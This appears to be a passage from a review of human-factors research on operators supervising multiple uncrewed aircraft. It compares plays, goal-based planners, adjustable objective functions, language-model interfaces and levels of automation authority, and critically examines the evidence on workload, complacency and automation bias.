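It is hard to collect much data on how people respond to a surprise. In an ordinary mission task, such as marking cars, each participant supplies dozens of observations, so chance variation averages out. With one unexpected event, each participant supplies only one response time, which may depend on where they happened to be looking. If response times vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, an experiment with ten people per condition has a standard error of about 9 seconds for the difference between two conditions. It would often miss a real difference of 10 seconds, and if it did detect one, it would probably overestimate it.

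Missed events may matter more than slow responses, but a small group cannot show that they are rare. Even if all 20 people in a group respond to the event, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 3 per cent, all of 100 people would have to respond.

Only the first unexpected event is a real surprise. Afterwards, participants know that the experimenters plan such events, and they may check every play more closely than they would on a real mission. Testing each person on ten events would therefore measure precisely how well operators handle poor fits they have learned to expect, rather than how well they handle a surprise. That skill matters too, because anyone who uses plays for long will learn where they fail, but Shaw's single event gives little evidence of how quickly people learn this.

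### When no play exists and when the only play fits badly

Miller, Shaw and others addressed this problem directly in a 2011 paper. The US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate sponsored the work, and five of the seven people behind it had also worked on Shaw's experiment. The team considered it already shown that plays help in the situations they were designed for, and was more interested in what happens in other situations. They called these "non-optimal play environments" (NOPE) and drew up a taxonomy of them. Its broadest division is between situations where no play exists for the behaviour the operator needs and situations where plays exist but fit poorly.

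The division matters because the two situations demand different things of the operator. The road example can illustrate both:

| Situation | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No play exists | A damaged aircraft has to be guided to an emergency landing field, and the Playbook contains only plays for watching and firing | Recognise that the menu has nothing to offer, and remember how to fly the route by waypoints |
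| A play exists but fits poorly | The traffic has left the road for a track under trees, and the road-watching play accepts the track as a valid road | Realise that a plan which looks normal will not work, then modify the play or abandon it |

When no play exists for an event, the gap is fairly obvious, and the main danger is that the operator is out of practice at manual control. Shaw's event, which nobody could handle without manual control, seems closest to this case. When a play exists but fits poorly, the operator may still be skilled at manual control but see no reason to use it, because the software accepts the command and draws a tidy route, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The play may fit badly from the start, when the operator is at least looking at the plan, or it may start well and stop fitting twenty minutes later, when the operator's attention is on another aircraft.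 The collapsed bridge is an example of the second.

Miller's team had run three experiments by 2011, and Shaw's was probably one of them. The experiments covered only some of the conditions in the taxonomy, so even uniformly good results would leave some kinds of poor fit untested. Only a general published outcome can be given here. Fern and colleagues count Shaw's experiment and the 2011 work, like Fern and Shively's, among the studies in which plays improved mission performance and workload.

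That finding covers whole missions, so it does not show how operators did during the events that the plays fitted poorly. If a mission contains thirty ordinary events and one that no play handles, operators with plays can score higher overall while doing worse on that one. A designer would want the two results separately, because poorly fitting events will be rare for a unit that flies over a familiar road every day but may be most of what a unit meets over a disaster area.

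### Lost practice, complacency and expectation

Miller and his co-authors named four things that might harm performance when plays fit imperfectly: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias (the habit of following an automated suggestion instead of checking it). The first three are the strongest reason to doubt good laboratory results, because they develop with use. Volunteers who have just learned to use plays may handle a surprise well simply because they do not yet rely on them.

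The effect of lost practice is the hardest to test. The volunteers in the 2018 experiment had fresh manual skills, unlike an operator who has called plays for six months and last built a route by hand during training. An experiment lasting a few sessions cannot reproduce that loss of practice, so a fast return to manual control in the laboratory is best read as an estimate for operators who keep in practice.

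Complacency, or checking the automation too little, is easier to study because it can develop within an experiment. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Anyone who controls several aircraft with plays is in this situation. The operator marks cars by hand in one window while a play runs in another.

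The two task loads in Shaw's experiment could therefore help show whether plays make operators complacent or mainly free up their attention. If they become complacent, operators with plays should lose some of their lead in responding to the event, or even fall behind, as the load rises, because busier operators have more reason to leave a play unchecked. If plays mainly free up attention, the lead should grow with the load, because spare attention is most useful when operators have little of it. The overall ranking favours the attention explanation, but only a comparison of the lead at each load could decide between the two.

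Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training did not eliminate it, so inexperience is not a convincing explanation either. Longer training should fix operators' rusty skills, but it may not make them check their plays.

How much people expect a failure depends on what happened before it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, an experiment on a simulated industrial process, participants first worked through several trials in which a decision aid was always right. The aid then failed for the first time, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none. This design matters because earlier studies that compared the two kinds of failure had mixed up the kind of failure with how much people expected it. If participants have already seen several cases of missing advice and then get wrong advice for the first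 time, they may respond worse to the wrong advice only because it surprises them.

The same design would suit plays, since a play that fits badly resembles wrong advice and a missing play resembles no advice. Two groups would fly ten missions in which every play worked. One would then face the traffic on the farm track, and the other would face the damaged aircraft. A third group would fly all ten missions by hand before facing either event. If the operators with plays still responded faster than the third group, complacency would be a much weaker objection. Testing the effects of lost practice would still require a longer study, in which some operators keep flying by hand once a week for several months and others use only plays until one fails.

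## What happened when operators stated goals and a planner assigned the aircraft?

A play sets out what the aircraft will do, and the operator can choose which aircraft do it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners tested a further step in delegation, in which the operator lists the jobs and a planner decides which vehicle does each one. The planner is software that turns stated goals into assignments and routes. In their testbed, OPS-USERS, one person supervises a simulated uncrewed aeroplane, helicopter, armed aircraft and boat. The mission is to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones with missiles.

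### A mission in OPS-USERS

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had the operator decide where to search and which tasks to include in the plan. The software handled timing, routes and the choice of vehicle.

At the start, the vehicles search by themselves, and grey shading on the map marks where undiscovered targets might be. When a sensor detects a target, the software alerts the operator, who labels it hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The software then schedules return visits to keep the target's position up to date. For a hostile target, it also creates a task for the armed aircraft, which follows the target until the operator approves the launch. The vehicles refuel without instruction. If they seem to be neglecting an area of the map, the operator can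 right-click there and create a search task with a priority and a time window.

Each new task has to share the same four vehicles with the others. Software at the ground station works out new schedules, and a button flashes green when a better one is ready. Pressing it opens a comparison of the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy that the operator can change. Coloured shapes show how much of the map the vehicles would search under each schedule and what share of the tasks at each priority it includes. The operator can try to add a task that the software left out by dragging it into the working copy, and the software then recalculates. If time, fuel or more important tasks rule it out, the software removes it again. The operator then accepts a new schedule or keeps the old one.

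The operator approves a set of tasks, and the vehicles divide it among themselves in an auction. Each vehicle bids the amount a task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. For example, if the aeroplane would gain 10 points by searching the north coast and 4 by tracking a tank, and the helicopter would gain 7 and 6 for the same tasks, the aeroplane searches the coast and the helicopter tracks the tank. The software can plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. If every vehicle could do every task, a person planning by hand would have more than a million (4¹⁰) ways to divide the tasks, even before deciding on their order.

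The planner is weaker at deciding where to look for targets that nobody has found yet. It divides the map into cells and stores the probability *p* that each cell contains such a target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the planner lowers that probability:

new *p* = *p* × (1 − *f*)

If a cell has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a target, that chance therefore drops to 4 per cent after a vehicle has observed 60 per cent of the cell. It can rise again because targets may move in from neighbouring cells. A vehicle set to search in its spare time takes the path most likely to reveal something, but it compares only paths of four waypoints, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With three ways onward from each waypoint, there would be 81 paths of four waypoints and 59,049 paths of ten. A vehicle can therefore keep searching nearby cells when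 an area on the far side of the map is more promising. The operator can correct this with a search task.

### Where the 50 per cent came from

Cummings and colleagues tested how much a person adds to this planner. Each of the 31 participants trained for about half an hour and then flew three ten-minute missions. The software presented a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. According to the paper's abstract, people guiding the planner improved system performance by up to 50 per cent.

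For the baseline, one person flew 27 missions, opening each new plan when prompted, accepting it unchanged and never creating a search task on their own initiative. This person presumably still identified targets and approved launches, since the software could not do either. The experiment therefore measured what operators add by steering and overruling the planner. It had no manual condition, so the 50 per cent figure is not evidence that stating goals works better than setting waypoints.

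| Measure | Operators who guided the planner, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every replanning interval, and up to 50% better |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with new plans every 30 or 45 seconds, but no reliable difference at 120 seconds |
| Share of time that found targets stayed tracked | No detectable gain |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No difference |

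The 50 per cent figure is thus the largest gain on the measure that improved most. That measure was important because the vehicles had to find a target before they could track or destroy it.

When new plans came only every 120 seconds, the obedient operator's vehicles searched about as much of the map as the other operators' vehicles but found fewer targets. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were better at judging which areas deserved a second visit and when to abandon a poor plan. They also explain that the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when plans came less often because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next plan, leaving the vehicles more time to search.

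Some of the advantage probably arose because the planner looked only a short way ahead, while a person can see the whole map and send a vehicle across it. A planner that looked further ahead might leave the operator less to improve. The experiment cannot separate the effect of sending vehicles across the map from the effect of changing proposed schedules, because the obedient operator did neither.

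Tracking offered little room for improvement, because the planner already kept found targets tracked for 79 to 99 per cent of the time and operators could help only by finding lost ones. For hostile targets, the software also kept the armed aircraft in position until the launch order came. Operators destroyed no more targets when they took a more active part in planning, yet Cummings and colleagues list neutralisation among the tasks that benefited from collaboration. They have a point about the division of labour, because a person must decide to fire.

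The largest problem with the 50 per cent figure is the choice of participants, because the comparison includes only nine of the 31. Cummings and colleagues call these nine "collaborators" because they followed the instruction to look at new plans when prompted. They changed about 30 per cent of the plans. The other 22 participants ignored the prompts or followed only some of them, and performed reliably worse.

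Leaving these participants out makes sense for finding out what a cooperative operator can add, but an organisation can't use the result to predict how everyone it trains will perform. The average gain across all 31 participants could be much smaller, and some may have done worse than the obedient operator. Cummings and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that operators who refuse to work with the planner can lower the whole system's performance.

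The obedient operator also took less than half a second to respond to a plan, because there was nothing to decide. The collaborators took time to think and still found more targets, so faster clicking does not explain their advantage. They were busy for an average of 44 per cent of the mission, not counting time spent watching the screen.

### Letting operators change what the planner optimises

A planner ranks possible plans using a formula called an objective function, which its designers usually fix before the mission. In the experiment above, operators could add tasks and reject plans, but they could not change the objective function. Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change it in a modified version of OPS-USERS, described in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*.

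Thirty students and researchers took part, ten with each of three interfaces. The first group had the original fixed formula, which favoured plans with many high-priority tasks and short travel times between them. The second group could choose one of five priorities at a time, and the third could tick any combination. The priorities were covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search and loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 in the formula and unselected ones had 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

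These weights can change which plan the planner selects. Suppose the planner adds up the weighted scores, and plan A scores 0.8 for area and 0.2 for tracking, while plan B scores 0.4 for area and 0.9 for tracking. Both plans score the same on the other three priorities, so those don't affect the choice.

| Selected priority | Plan A | Plan B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.81 | 0.445 | A |
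| Tracking only | 0.24 | 0.92 | B |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |

An operator with the single-choice interface who wants both area and tracking has to keep switching between them.

Each participant flew two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. In the standard mission, participants had to track every target they found and destroy the hostile ones. In the changing mission, they received new orders every five minutes. They first had to cover as much area as possible, then search two quarters of the map, then track every target closely, and finally destroy all hostile targets. They were not allowed to destroy anything during the first ten minutes.

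Being able to change the formula made no reliable difference to overall mission performance. The three groups did not differ detectably in the area they searched, the targets they found, how well they tracked them or how many hostile targets they destroyed. The interfaces may still have differed in quality, because with ten people per group, a comparison of two groups will usually detect only large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

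The single-choice group did find more targets than the others in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders made finding targets the top priority. The interface suited this phase because it let participants give that goal almost all the weight in the formula.

The single-choice interface may also have caused the most serious errors. All three participants who destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it were in the single-choice group. If the interface had no effect, all three would be in that group about 3 per cent of the time, which is suggestive but rests on only three people. Every launch needed the operator's approval, so the planner could not have fired by itself. Clare and colleagues think more interaction raised the chance of a mistake. Single-choice participants changed their priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for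 those who could tick several.

The evidence on situation awareness favours the tick-box interface. Clare and colleagues measured awareness by asking participants questions about the mission in a chat window, and by checking how accurately they relabelled unknown targets when chat messages revealed whether these were friendly or hostile. Both adjustable groups relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed group. On the chat questions, the tick-box group was reliably more accurate than the single-choice group, but its lead over the fixed group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Clare and colleagues nevertheless treat that lead as significant in their discussion.

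Both measures depend on reading chat messages. A participant who knew where every vehicle was but neglected the chat window would score badly on both. The adjustable interfaces may have improved participants' understanding of the mission, or only left them more time to read the chat.

The workload results are consistent with a small amount of extra time. The groups did not differ in utilisation or in how busy they felt, and they spent similar amounts of time comparing schedules. In the changing mission, the experimenters timed responses to two chat questions and two requests to create a search task. The tick-box group answered both questions faster than the fixed group, and the single-choice group answered one of them faster. Neither group responded faster than the fixed group to the search-task requests, or to any of the prompts timed in the standard mission.

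In his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) had expected a larger saving, because operators should need fewer mental steps to judge a plan if the planner optimises what they want. Operators answered chat messages faster, which fits this idea, but the time they spent comparing schedules did not fall as it should have.

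Participants in the tick-box group rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they achieved no more overall than the others. An earlier experiment reviewed by Clare and colleagues found a similar gap between operators' opinions and their results. Six people planned missions for several aircraft before take-off, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. They most liked the interface that gave them the most control over the formula, but an interface with a fixed formula produced the best plans, judged by target value and mission time. The experimenters thought participants had also considered risk and distance, which the score left out, so a plan could score lower because the operator had a different idea of a good mission.

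That possibility applies less to OPS-USERS, because the five priorities closely matched the measures that participants knew the experimenters would use to judge them. But the fixed group's planner used a different formula. As Clare and colleagues acknowledge, any difference between the groups could therefore come from better weights as well as from the freedom to change them.

The type of mission had a clearer effect than the interface. Participants found 11 per cent more targets in the changing mission than in the standard one, whichever interface they used. Clare and colleagues cannot tell whether the new orders guided people towards a better strategy or merely reminded them of their goals. The opening order to look for new targets, which nobody in the standard mission received, probably helped as well. Much of the improvement could come from a good instruction at the right moment.

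### How a planner's mistakes differ from a play's

Unlike operators with plays, those in OPS-USERS could not give a task to a particular vehicle. An operator who wanted the helicopter to stay near a harbour could only arrange this indirectly, for example by creating a search task there and hoping the helicopter would win the auction.

A new task can also affect vehicles that seem unrelated to it. Suppose the boat is tracking a suspicious ship when the operator asks for a search of the next bay. If the boat is the most efficient vehicle to send, the planner may move it there and assign the aeroplane to track the ship, which makes the aeroplane abandon a search farther north. Each change may be sensible, but the operator asked only for the bay search. A play for two named aircraft would mostly affect those two.

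Plays and planners also go wrong for different reasons. In the farm-track example, the road-watching play failed because its built-in method did not suit a track under trees. A planner can choose a good method and still produce a bad plan because its formula leaves out something the operator cares about. For example, if the formula omits fog, the planner may send an aircraft with a camera into fog and give the plan a high score. A new plan that scores 1 per cent higher also counts as better, even if the operator was satisfied with the old one and would rather keep it. Cummings and colleagues describe closing this gap between the planner's assumptions and people's expectations as an important problem for future research.

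Adjusting the formula can close part of the gap, but each setting has side effects the operator needs to know about. When an operator in the second experiment made area coverage the only priority, the vehicles ignored the search tasks the operator had created and stopped actively following known targets. An operator who had forgotten this could easily think the planner was broken.

Several participants distrusted the planner. One complained that it left tasks unassigned while vehicles appeared idle. Another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The planner may have been right in some of these cases, since a vehicle that looks idle may not have enough fuel for the task. Participants knew little about the algorithm's constraints, so they could not easily tell a bad plan from a good one.

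A poor assignment may also be harder to notice than a failing play. An operator can see in the video that a play has sent a camera along an empty road, whereas there is no video of an area the planner neglected. The schedule comparison helps by showing how much of the map and how many tasks each plan covers, but two plans that look equally complete could search very different places.

Clare and colleagues argue that the Playbook may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because operators choose from ready-made plays instead of telling the planner what they want. Their experiment did not include plays, so it did not test this claim. In the 2018 experiment, operators using the Playbook could always go back to setting waypoints, an advantage that OPS-USERS lacked. The participant who had to "trick" the planner was looking for a lower level of control that OPS-USERS did not offer.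 The adjustable formula is close to what Miller calls a policy, which ranks outcomes, and ranking outcomes is a clumsy way to send a particular helicopter to a particular harbour.

### Assigning tasks compared with assigning vehicles

A 2014 study tested whether operators do better when they give up the choice of vehicle, which neither OPS-USERS experiment had tested. One operator either assigned tasks to each vehicle individually (vehicle-based control) or listed the tasks and let the vehicles work out how to divide them (task-based control). Overall performance was significantly better with task-based control, and it held up better when the workload increased.

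These findings concern the performance and workload of human operators, and the abstract attributes none of them to a mathematical model of the operator. Previous video gaming experience affected how well people performed, although a small amount was enough. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect in the conditions tested but provides no basis for estimating how many more vehicles one person could handle.

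The result makes sense because, with vehicle-based control, the operator has to solve the assignment problem that the OPS-USERS planner solves in under a second, and do so again whenever a new target appears. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better assignments and some from having fewer instructions to give. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the software suggest a vehicle for each task while the operator still entered every assignment by hand.

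Although this result favoured task-based control, the researchers recommended a flexible system in which operators focus on the main goal but can take lower-level control when they need it. Delegation theory recommends the same. Such a system would have answered the complaint about tricking the planner, but it would complicate the auction, because a vehicle the operator has reserved can no longer go to the highest bidder.

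### Orders in ordinary language

In OPS-USERS, operators stated their goals with mouse clicks, priorities and tick boxes. Newer systems use a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, to turn an ordinary sentence into a mission for one or more aircraft. Research on these systems has so far produced more evidence about the software than about its operators.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several aircraft. The simulated aircraft located the incident in 95.7 per cent of 255 missions. The developers have not yet compared the system with operators controlling the aircraft manually, but they plan to do so next.

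Two other projects did involve people but collected only their opinions. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional experience of drones or robots watched recordings of aircraft carrying out tasks under different control systems. The paper reports that the viewers preferred its system to simpler language-model designs. The viewers gave the aircraft no instructions, so their preferences cannot show whether an operator would finish a mission faster or notice a mistake.

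In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants monitored a simulated mission to find and prioritise casualties. They compared a basic interface with one that included an AI assistant. A questionnaire covered mental demand, effort, frustration, trust in the assistant and the clarity of its messages. An assistant that writes clearly could score well on all of these even if its advice were poor.

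The comparison planned for UAV-SwarmAgent would be closer to the older experiments. Its developers intend to measure planning time, workload and error detection when people give instructions in ordinary language and when they set waypoints by hand. Error detection is especially important because ordinary language adds another way for a plan to go wrong. If an operator asks the aircraft to "check the bridge first" and the map contains two bridges, the software may choose the wrong one and produce a plan that is otherwise sound.

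## Is giving automation more authority the same as delegating at a higher level?

In the road example, the software can turn a camera back to the road after every bend in the flight path without anyone's approval. It can also plan a whole patrol for two aircraft and then wait for the operator to accept the plan. The software has much more authority over the camera movement than over the patrol plan, even though the plan is a far larger job.

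Research on authority usually contrasts two arrangements, which match Miller's "approval" and "override". Under management by consent, the software acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it in time. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's ten-level scale, where manual control is level 1. Experiments with these "levels of automation" mainly varied authority rather than delegation level.

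### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), one operator searched for targets with one, two or four aircraft. The experiment compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with software advice that was right either every time or 95 per cent of the time. According to the summary in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, though not always the lowest workload ratings. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose.

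Only the comparison between management by consent and management by exception isolates the effect of authority, because the software made the same kind of proposal in both. Manual operators received no proposals, so their trouble with four aircraft shows that they needed help, but not that the software needed authority to act without their consent. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that Ruff's team applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management alike. The results cannot show which of these jobs benefited.

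A follow-up by Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) did not find the earlier advantage of consent over exception. With two and four aircraft, performance and workload were no different under consent than under exception. Operators under exception tended to carry out the software's recommendation themselves before the software could. The team then kept the number of aircraft at four and varied the time operators had to stop an action. Performance again did not differ between consent and exception, but shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance.

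Operators had in effect turned management by exception back into management by consent. The software had the authority to act alone but seldom did, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when it does. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators either distrusted the recommendations or did not evaluate them properly. Operators may also have clicked because they agreed with a recommendation and saw no reason to wait for the countdown.

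### When the advice is often wrong

McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, conclude from earlier experiments that imperfect automation can still help when its reliability is above roughly 80 per cent, although the threshold depends on the task. Prabhala and Gallimore (2004), in *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, tested less reliable automation. Twelve volunteers each supervised three simulated combat aircraft while software labelled targets as friend or foe, correctly in either 50 or 75 per cent of cases. The software was always on, always off, or under the volunteer's control.

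Volunteers did best when they could switch the software on and off. With the 50 per cent version, they identified about 96 per cent of targets correctly, compared with 90 per cent without the software and 86 per cent when it was always on. Each mission had 18 targets, so being able to switch the software on and off gave them about one more correct identification per mission than manual control.

Prabhala and Gallimore suggest that people trusted the software too much when it was always on, but their own figures give this little support. Volunteers correctly identified 86 per cent of the targets that the software had labelled correctly and 85 per cent of those it had not. People who just followed the labels would have done far worse on the second group. The software may have distracted volunteers more than it tempted them to rely on it.

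The benefit of the switch is also hard to explain. Volunteers who had it scored 96 per cent even on targets they identified with the software off, when they had no more help than under manual control. They may have turned the software off when the task was easy. The software never acted on a target by itself, so the experiment tested control over a source of advice, and the job was the same small one in every condition.

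### Four kinds of help with one schedule

Mitchell and colleagues built a testbed called MAUVE, in which one operator supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves and started with a complete plan for 19 targets in 30 minutes. At each target, the operator had 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it. Some targets also needed a damage check, which the operator had to schedule beforehand.

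Unexpected events disrupted the plan 7 times in one mission and 13 times in the other. New targets and threat areas appeared, headquarters cancelled attacks, and aircraft developed faults and had to return to base. The operator then had to change routes, move targets between aircraft or ask headquarters to postpone an attack.

Twelve people took part, most of them with military experience. Each flew both missions with one of four kinds of help:

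| Level | Schedule display | Advice on rescheduling | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Table of times | None | Operator |
| Passive | Coloured timeline | None | Operator |
| Active | Timeline with busy periods highlighted | Which attack to postpone | Operator |
| Super active | Coloured timeline | None | Software, unless the operator stops it |

The researchers matched the manual, passive, active and super active levels to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, but the steps between them differ in kind. Manual and passive operators had the same information and authority, and only the display differed. At the active level, the automation also gave advice about the schedule. At the super active level, it stopped giving that advice and took over arming and firing, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds' notice. The results showed no steady trend from manual to super active,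 and these differences would have made one hard to interpret.

With 7 unexpected events, the four groups scored about equally well. With 13, the super active group did best and the active group worst. Cummings and Mitchell write that the active group did reliably worse than all the others, but in the original 2005 analysis the only reliable gap was between the active and super active groups. Each group had three people, so one confused operator could have shifted a group's average a lot.

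### How a recommendation led operators to fix the whole schedule

The active display was supposed to prevent overload. Its timeline covered the next 15 minutes, and the software looked for periods when several aircraft would be arming, firing or checking damage at once. It highlighted those periods, muted the other colours and recommended postponing an attack. The other colours returned only when the operator had dealt with every busy period.

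Suppose aircraft 1 and 3 are both due to fire in twelve minutes. The software recommends postponing aircraft 3's attack, and headquarters agrees. The delay makes aircraft 3 late for its next target, where its attack now clashes with aircraft 2's, so the software highlights a new busy period. While the operator works on that one, aircraft 4 has reached its target, and its 30 seconds for arming and firing run out.

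Each recommendation removed one clash but could create another, because the software did not account for the whole schedule. Operators tried to plan the whole schedule themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues observed them working on problems far ahead in the schedule while aircraft needed immediate attention. In the busier mission, active operators asked for an average of 27 postponements, compared with 5 to 16 in the other groups. Manual operators, who could not easily see clashes between aircraft, used postponements only when they were about to miss a deadline.

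The highlighting also made distant predictions look as certain as near ones. A clash predicted within the next five minutes was likely to happen, while one predicted 10 to 15 minutes ahead might disappear after the next unexpected event. Operators knew the predictions could be wrong, but Cummings and Mitchell report that operators under pressure treated them all as equally likely.

The count of 27 requests is weaker evidence for this account than the observations. The software recommended postponements, so operators who just obeyed it would also have made many requests. The passive group is more informative, because it had the same timeline without the highlighting or advice and did not show the same drop in awareness under pressure. This suggests that the prompts caused the drop, although the two groups had only six people in total.

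Mitchell and colleagues also blame poor judgement of the odds. The chance that headquarters would approve a request made *t* seconds before the deadline was

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

This gives 86 per cent at 15 minutes, 49 per cent at five minutes and 12 per cent at one minute. Operators often kept asking until the last moment, which was less irrational than it looks because an answer took only five seconds and they could ask again as often as they liked. If the simulator decided each request independently, asking every five seconds through the last minute would succeed 58 per cent of the time. Their main mistake was spending a whole minute on one target while three other aircraft went without attention.

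### Did operators trust the software too much?

Automation bias, or following the software without checking it, would be most dangerous at the super active level, where the software fired unless someone stopped it. Sometimes headquarters cancelled an attack through a red chat message and a sound. At this level, the operator then had to veto the firing or remove the target from the plan, or the aircraft would destroy a target it should have spared.

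Operators across all four groups destroyed eight such targets, one in the quieter mission and seven in the busier one. The super active group made more of these mistakes than the passive and active groups, which Cummings and Mitchell take as evidence of automation bias.

The comparison with manual control weakens their case. Manual operators destroyed the most wrong targets, and they had armed and fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those mistakes to workload and a routine way of scanning the screens. Workload could also explain some of the super active group's mistakes. The four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.878), but eight mistakes are too few to detect any but a very large difference.

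The researchers count all eight as errors of commission, but those made by super active operators were errors of omission. These operators only had to miss a message for the wrong target to be destroyed, whereas manual operators had to press two buttons.

Super active operators caught most of the cancelled attacks. They correctly stopped the arming or firing 13 times, eight of them by removing the target from the plan, which took more steps than using the veto button. The three operators should have received about 15 cancellations in total, so they failed at most about twice. That is too often when weapons are involved, but it doesn't suggest that they had stopped paying attention.

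Part of the argument that the super active group was complacent is that it made mistakes despite scoring highest for awareness of the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell say that the awareness scores came from questions in the chat window. The 2005 report gives the same statistical results but says that the researchers had dropped the chat questions and used observers' ratings instead. One of the two ratings for current awareness was how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had not noticed them. Software that fires by itself shortens that wait even if the operator is looking elsewhere, so the group's high score may partly reflect the automatic firing.

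Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a mistaken automatic action could have very serious consequences, as with weapons, but may suit reconnaissance. This advice is sensible even if automation bias played no part, because management by exception lets a weapon fire when the operator is too busy to respond, which management by consent would prevent.

### Authority over small actions

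The super active software pressed two buttons at the right time, up to 38 times in a mission, but did not choose the targets or routes. The experiment therefore gave software the most authority over some of the smallest actions, and no group could state a goal and have the software build a new plan. The super active group's good scores suggest that taking over frequent, urgent actions can help. Neither those scores nor the active group's poor ones show whether handing over whole missions would help.

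Giving the automation more authority also did not remove the operators' largest source of delay, which was failing to notice that an aircraft needed attention. This accounted for 63 per cent of the time aircraft spent waiting for attention in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a later modelling study, estimated that such lapses reduce the number of aircraft one person can control by 36 per cent, even under management by exception. An aircraft heading into a new threat area needs a new route whether or not it may fire without asking. Software with the goal "reach these targets and avoid the threats" could find that route itself, so delegating at a higher level might remove some of the waiting that remains when automation only has more authority.

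Higher-level delegation can also make it riskier to give automation more authority, because larger plans take longer to check. Thirty seconds is enough to see whether one target is still on the list, but probably not enough to find a bad assignment in a plan for four aircraft. In the Ruff team's follow-up, shorter time limits hurt performance even with single recommendations. An experiment could test this by having operators approve or veto proposals for either single routes or whole patrols. If checking time is the problem, moving from approval to veto should do little harm with single routes and much more with patrols.

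## Do pilots and military operators show the same pattern as untrained volunteers?

Many participants in the experiments so far were students, gamers or other volunteers, although most of the twelve in the MAUVE experiment had military experience. Professional operators might gain less from plays because they already control aircraft well by hand, or they might gain more because someone who has flown real missions can see sooner whether a plan makes sense.

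Much like untrained volunteers, pilots and military operators like giving broad orders but want to be able to direct a single aircraft in detail when they need to. The two groups also lose track of aircraft in similar ways. It is harder to tell whether delegation improves professionals' missions, because few experiments gave them the same mission at different delegation levels, and several relied mainly on their opinions.

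### Scouting ahead of a transport helicopter

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich put the operator in the cockpit of a simulated military helicopter. *Auftragsbasierte Multi-UAV-Führung aus dem Helikoptercockpit durch kognitive Automation* (Uhrmann, 2013) describes a typical mission. The helicopter collects troops from a forward base and lands them near a site they have to secure, while uncrewed aircraft fly ahead to look for danger. In Uhrmann's example, three aircraft scout the alternative corridors into the area, a second landing zone and the site itself.

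Uhrmann wants the helicopter's commander to direct the uncrewed aircraft, because a request to a separate control station takes time. If the first landing zone turns out to be unsafe, the commander needs pictures of the second at once and has no time to explain this to someone on the ground. The commander also has no time to place waypoints for three aircraft, so the commander gives each one a task, such as scouting a certain route. Software aboard the aircraft breaks the task into steps and plans the flight.

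Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, call such an order a vehicle task. It goes to exactly one aircraft and must contain all the information the software needs, including the place, action, timing and any constraints. The commander still does most of the coordination between aircraft. In the road example, a vehicle task is closest to the automated function for one aircraft, so it is a middle level of delegation.

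The group tested the idea with German helicopter pilots, who each directed three aircraft from a two-seat cockpit during a transport mission, and reported lower workload and better performance. This general result does not show how large the benefit was, or how much of it came from the higher level of delegation rather than from good route planning.

Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, added planning software and let either it or the crew change the mission plan or start a task. He chose this arrangement because he thinks designers can hardly know in advance whether the crew or the software will be better at a particular part of the problem. Eight German Army aviators flew complete simulated missions with and without the planner.

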